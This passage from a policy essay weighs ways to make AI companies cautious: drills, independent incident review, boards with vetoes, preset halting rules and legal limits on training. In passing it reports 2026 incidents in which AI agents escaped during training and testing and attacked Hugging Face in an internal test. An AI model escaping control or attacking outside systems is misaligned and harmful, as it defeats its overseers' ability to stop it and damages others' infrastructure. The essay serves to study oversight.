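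In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), Paul Bracken describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game in which the US defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer secretly took part. The players used real American plans, and the simulated war killed half a billion people in its first exchanges. Bracken thinks the result persuaded officials to drop some of their ideas about limited nuclear war. If he is right, Cohen is too pessimistic in thinking that leaders learn restraint only from real fear. But American policy was changing for several other reasons at the time, so the game may explain only part of the change.

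The lesson soon faded in Meyer's hurricane experiments, so a single afternoon's exercise, however dramatic, probably won't keep a chief executive careful for years. Researchers could test fairly easily whether the effect lasts by inviting a random half of a group of officials to take part and comparing the two halves' decisions six months later.

Drills can also test the equipment, whether or not they change anyone's attitude. If OpenAI's staff had practised stopping a harmless run, they might have found the fault in the automatic shutdown before September's escape. They could test the newer 35-second stop in the same way.

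### Independent review of incidents

A good review lets people learn from others' experience. Airlines and heart surgeons learned this way to some extent, but coal mines hardly did.

AI companies would first have to find their incidents and report them promptly. The reporting rules would also have to cover the right incidents. In June, OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. A law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the most serious incident of the year, unless lawmakers counted internal use as deployment.

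The reviewers also need to be independent of the people they review. OpenAI assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee the Hugging Face investigation. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders don't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. If it had, it would be reviewing its own response. In aviation, a separate agency that doesn't run or regulate airlines does the investigating, and AI has no established equivalent.

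### Mixed boards and vetoes

Putting one survivor on a board, as a compromise between ignoring experience and requiring it, wouldn't change the board's average caution much. If a seven-member board's decisions reflect its members' average caution, replacing one member with someone 0.2 standard deviations more cautious makes the board 0.2 ÷ 7, or about 0.03, standard deviations more cautious. To have a larger effect, the survivor would have to persuade the other members or tell them something they didn't know.

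A strong board seems able to restrain an executive's personal leanings, whatever its members have lived through. But the central bankers' experience affected their joint decisions, so board members with similar histories could all overlook the same risks.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership fits that description. Its members have expertise in health, security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety. OpenAI's committee does have such a member, Christiano. However, few people know enough to serve on the committee or advise the government's AI testing centre, and his appointment limits what he can do at the centre. He still advises it but has to stay out of all its model evaluations and anything else there that concerns OpenAI.

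A veto gives a cautious minority more influence than a vote does. Suppose the managers would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous releases, and a second reviewer with a veto would also approve 10%. If their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous releases get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of safe releases, together they block 19% of them. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do compared with delaying a useful one.

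When both reviewers rely on the same information, their errors are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's managers brief the Safety and Security Committee on their own safety evaluations. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own oversight staff. OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had a say in decisions such as the company's Pentagon contract.

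Under Delaware's conditions, the committee's strongest measure is to halt a release, but the escapes of 2026 happened before release, during training and testing. The committee also oversees development and may be able to require changes there. But training would need to be stopped within minutes, which a committee of part-time directors can't do.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *The President and the Bomb* (2018) that before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary should certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. This would slow a rash president without delaying a response to an attack already under way. But the president appoints both officials and could dismiss one who refused, so the check would be weakest against a rash president.

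### Rules set in advance

Before anyone is under pressure, a halting rule sets out which events will stop the work. This ought to help a leader who has never seen a disaster, because following a rule takes less judgement than making a new decision. If a rule had required the test to end after any unexplained contact between isolated agents, OpenAI's responders would have had little to decide on 27 June.

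Such rules only help if someone finishes writing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level, and the company had meant to specify them before any model got that far. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not done so when it judged that Astra had reached that level, and it had to improvise. The August pause gave it some time, but it was still specifying the safeguards during the emergency.

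The rules also have to hold when the people they constrain want to drop them. In February Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and no outsider could hold it to them. Legal force can help, but the law may enforce only the weaker promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain objects that this document, the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties in California, omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level and mostly covers models released outside the company. OpenAI answers that the older framework remains the foundation and goes beyond what the law requires. That may be true, but a company can more easily abandon a promise that no regulator can enforce.

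In a military crisis, a preset rule can be very dangerous if it commits a country to act. If an automatic system had controlled American missiles in 1979, the training tape that somebody loaded by mistake that year could have started a war. A rule that can only delay or cancel an attack is much less dangerous, although an enemy who knew about the delay might try to exploit it. The equivalent for AI is a system that can shut a model down automatically but needs a person to restart it.

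### Legal power outside the company

Every arrangement inside a company leaves the final decision with people who may lose money by stopping. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of Anthropic's structure will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as an admission that it won't slow down much on its own. The company will accept outside evaluators but wants other limits to apply to the whole industry.

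In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei asks for a law to impose those limits but doesn't want a general pause. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

OpenAI's June proposal gave the government a much smaller role. The federal testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The testing would produce useful information, but companies would still decide whether to deploy their models, as they do now. OpenAI's later proposal for shared thresholds is closer to Amodei's position.

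The case for outside power rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. The European Commission's moves against OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that an outside authority can act without first experiencing an accident itself. But the penalties have to be large enough to matter. Violations of California's law can cost a company millions of dollars. Mowshowitz cites a figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a $5 million fine would equal about 40 minutes of revenue. A company would find it much harder to treat an order to stop training as a business expense.

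Critics fear, with reason, that large companies will shape the law to suit themselves. A 90-day wait and a team of resident evaluators would burden a small developer much more than a large one. Governments could reduce this risk by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as OpenAI suggests for compulsory testing. Governments also have to hire people who understand the technology, often from the companies they would be regulating. These officials are as likely as executives to be swayed by their own experience. A regulator who had lived through an AI accident might block too much, while one who had seen ten harmless escapes might block too little. An agency with the power to stop training would therefore need written thresholds and outside review of its own decisions.
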